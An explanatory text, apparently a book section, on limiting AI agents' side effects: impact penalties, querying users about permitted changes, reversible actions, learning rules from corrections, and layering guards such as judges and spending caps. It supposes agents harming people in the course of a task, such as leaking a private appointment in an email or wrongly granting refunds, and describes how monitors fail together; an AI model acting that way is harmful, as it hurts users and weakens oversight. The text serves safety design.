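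Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which can be random. With Qᵢ(s, a) as the reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ as doing nothing, the penalty is proportional to

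Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also applies when the agent gains abilities, which discourages it from acquiring power it doesn't need. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tried the method in SafeLife, a game with larger and more complex worlds, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects.

Both penalties would work poorly for the robot with the knife. The robot can pick the knife up again, so leaving it on the table barely limits what the robot can do later. The child's injury is irreversible, but the penalties count it only if the robot's model predicts it. Email has the opposite problem. Nobody can unsend a message, so a penalty on irreversible change also applies to harmless messages.

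*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks the user which side effects are allowed. The agent knows that it may change some features of its surroundings and must not change others. It leaves the remaining features alone unless the user permits a change. To limit the number of questions, it chooses those that minimise its worst-case regret, which is how far its plan could fall short of the best plan it would have found if it had known every permitted change.

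For example, suppose a robot can reach a switch in 2 minutes by crossing a carpet, in 6 by moving a box, or in 10 by going around both. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet or move the box, and it may ask one question:

- If it asks about the carpet and the answer is yes, it takes the fastest route. If the answer is no, it goes around, although moving the box might have been fine. The worst-case regret is 10 − 6 = 4 minutes.
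- If it asks about the box and the answer is no, it goes around, although crossing the carpet might have been fine. The worst-case regret is 10 − 2 = 8 minutes.

The robot should ask about the carpet. This avoids both needless damage and constant questions, but the robot can ask only about features in its model. In a later paper, Zhang, Durfee and Singh extended the approach to cases where the agent has no safe plan at first and must ask questions to find one.

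### Reversible actions

Designers of language-model agents can use a simpler version of the same idea by treating irreversible actions differently. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) singles out commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish something, and proposes confirmation before they run and cancellation where the system supports it. Claude Code's auto mode also takes reversibility into account, letting edits to project files skip the classifier because the user can restore the files with version control.

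A designer can also make more actions reversible. An agent can move files to a bin instead of deleting them, work on a copy of a database, or send emails through software that holds them for ten minutes. These measures let people undo mistakes the designer didn't foresee, but only if somebody notices in time, for example by checking the outbox before an email goes out.

Restoring the agent's own change may not undo its consequences either. Rebooking a flight cancelled by mistake can cost more if the fare has risen. The robot can take the knife off the table only until the child reaches it. Undo therefore suits changes that stay inside a system the operator controls until somebody has checked them.

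### Learning from corrections

When somebody notices a harm, the designer can add the missing rule. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can do much of this work. A developer tries out the agent before release, marks each run as right or wrong, and explains what should have happened. A second model then revises a record of when each tool may be used.

For the test, they found places in customer-service benchmarks where the written policy disagreed with the expected behaviour. For each of these, they wrote three related tasks to check whether a correction carried over, giving 21 for an airline and 9 for a retailer. On the airline's related tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the following success rates:

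| Feedback | Average success | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Right or wrong only | 31% | 0% |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Correct rule written by a person | 90% | 87% |

Explanations mattered because just saying "wrong" doesn't identify the faulty clause. But even a good explanation can lead to the wrong rule at first. The airline's policy allowed refunds under travel insurance for health or weather reasons, and a tester explained that the insurance also covers other unforeseen circumstances. The revised rule let a customer cancel voluntarily, and a later correction separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. Between the two corrections, the agent was too permissive, so a safety rule learned this way needs review before it replaces the old one.

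Choi and colleagues give examples of rules that were too strict, such as one that refused a valid refund. A tester sees the refusal and can object. A missing prohibition is harder to learn, because the run looks successful unless the tester recognises the harm. The 74% is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an agent would learn to keep knives away from children. If most hazards are very rare, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, each correction also prevents only a tiny share of future harm.

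### Combining guards

Since these guards fail in different ways, a designer can cover some of one guard's gaps with another. The designer could allow the calendar agent to use only its three tools. A judge could compare each draft email with the private events that the agent has read, and the software could hold the draft until the user has seen it. If a draft mentions the medical appointment, the judge or the user may catch it, and the designer can then add a rule. The default denial would not stop this leak, but it would prevent the agent from publishing the calendar with a tool that somebody connects later.

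Guards that use the same information tend to fail together. The rule-writing model, the judge and a parent watching the same video may all approve the knife plan if the camera misses the child. Limiting the damage an agent can do helps even then, because it doesn't depend on recognising the danger. Capping spending, slowing a robot arm or blocking access to live customer data makes many mistakes less serious, including ones nobody predicted.
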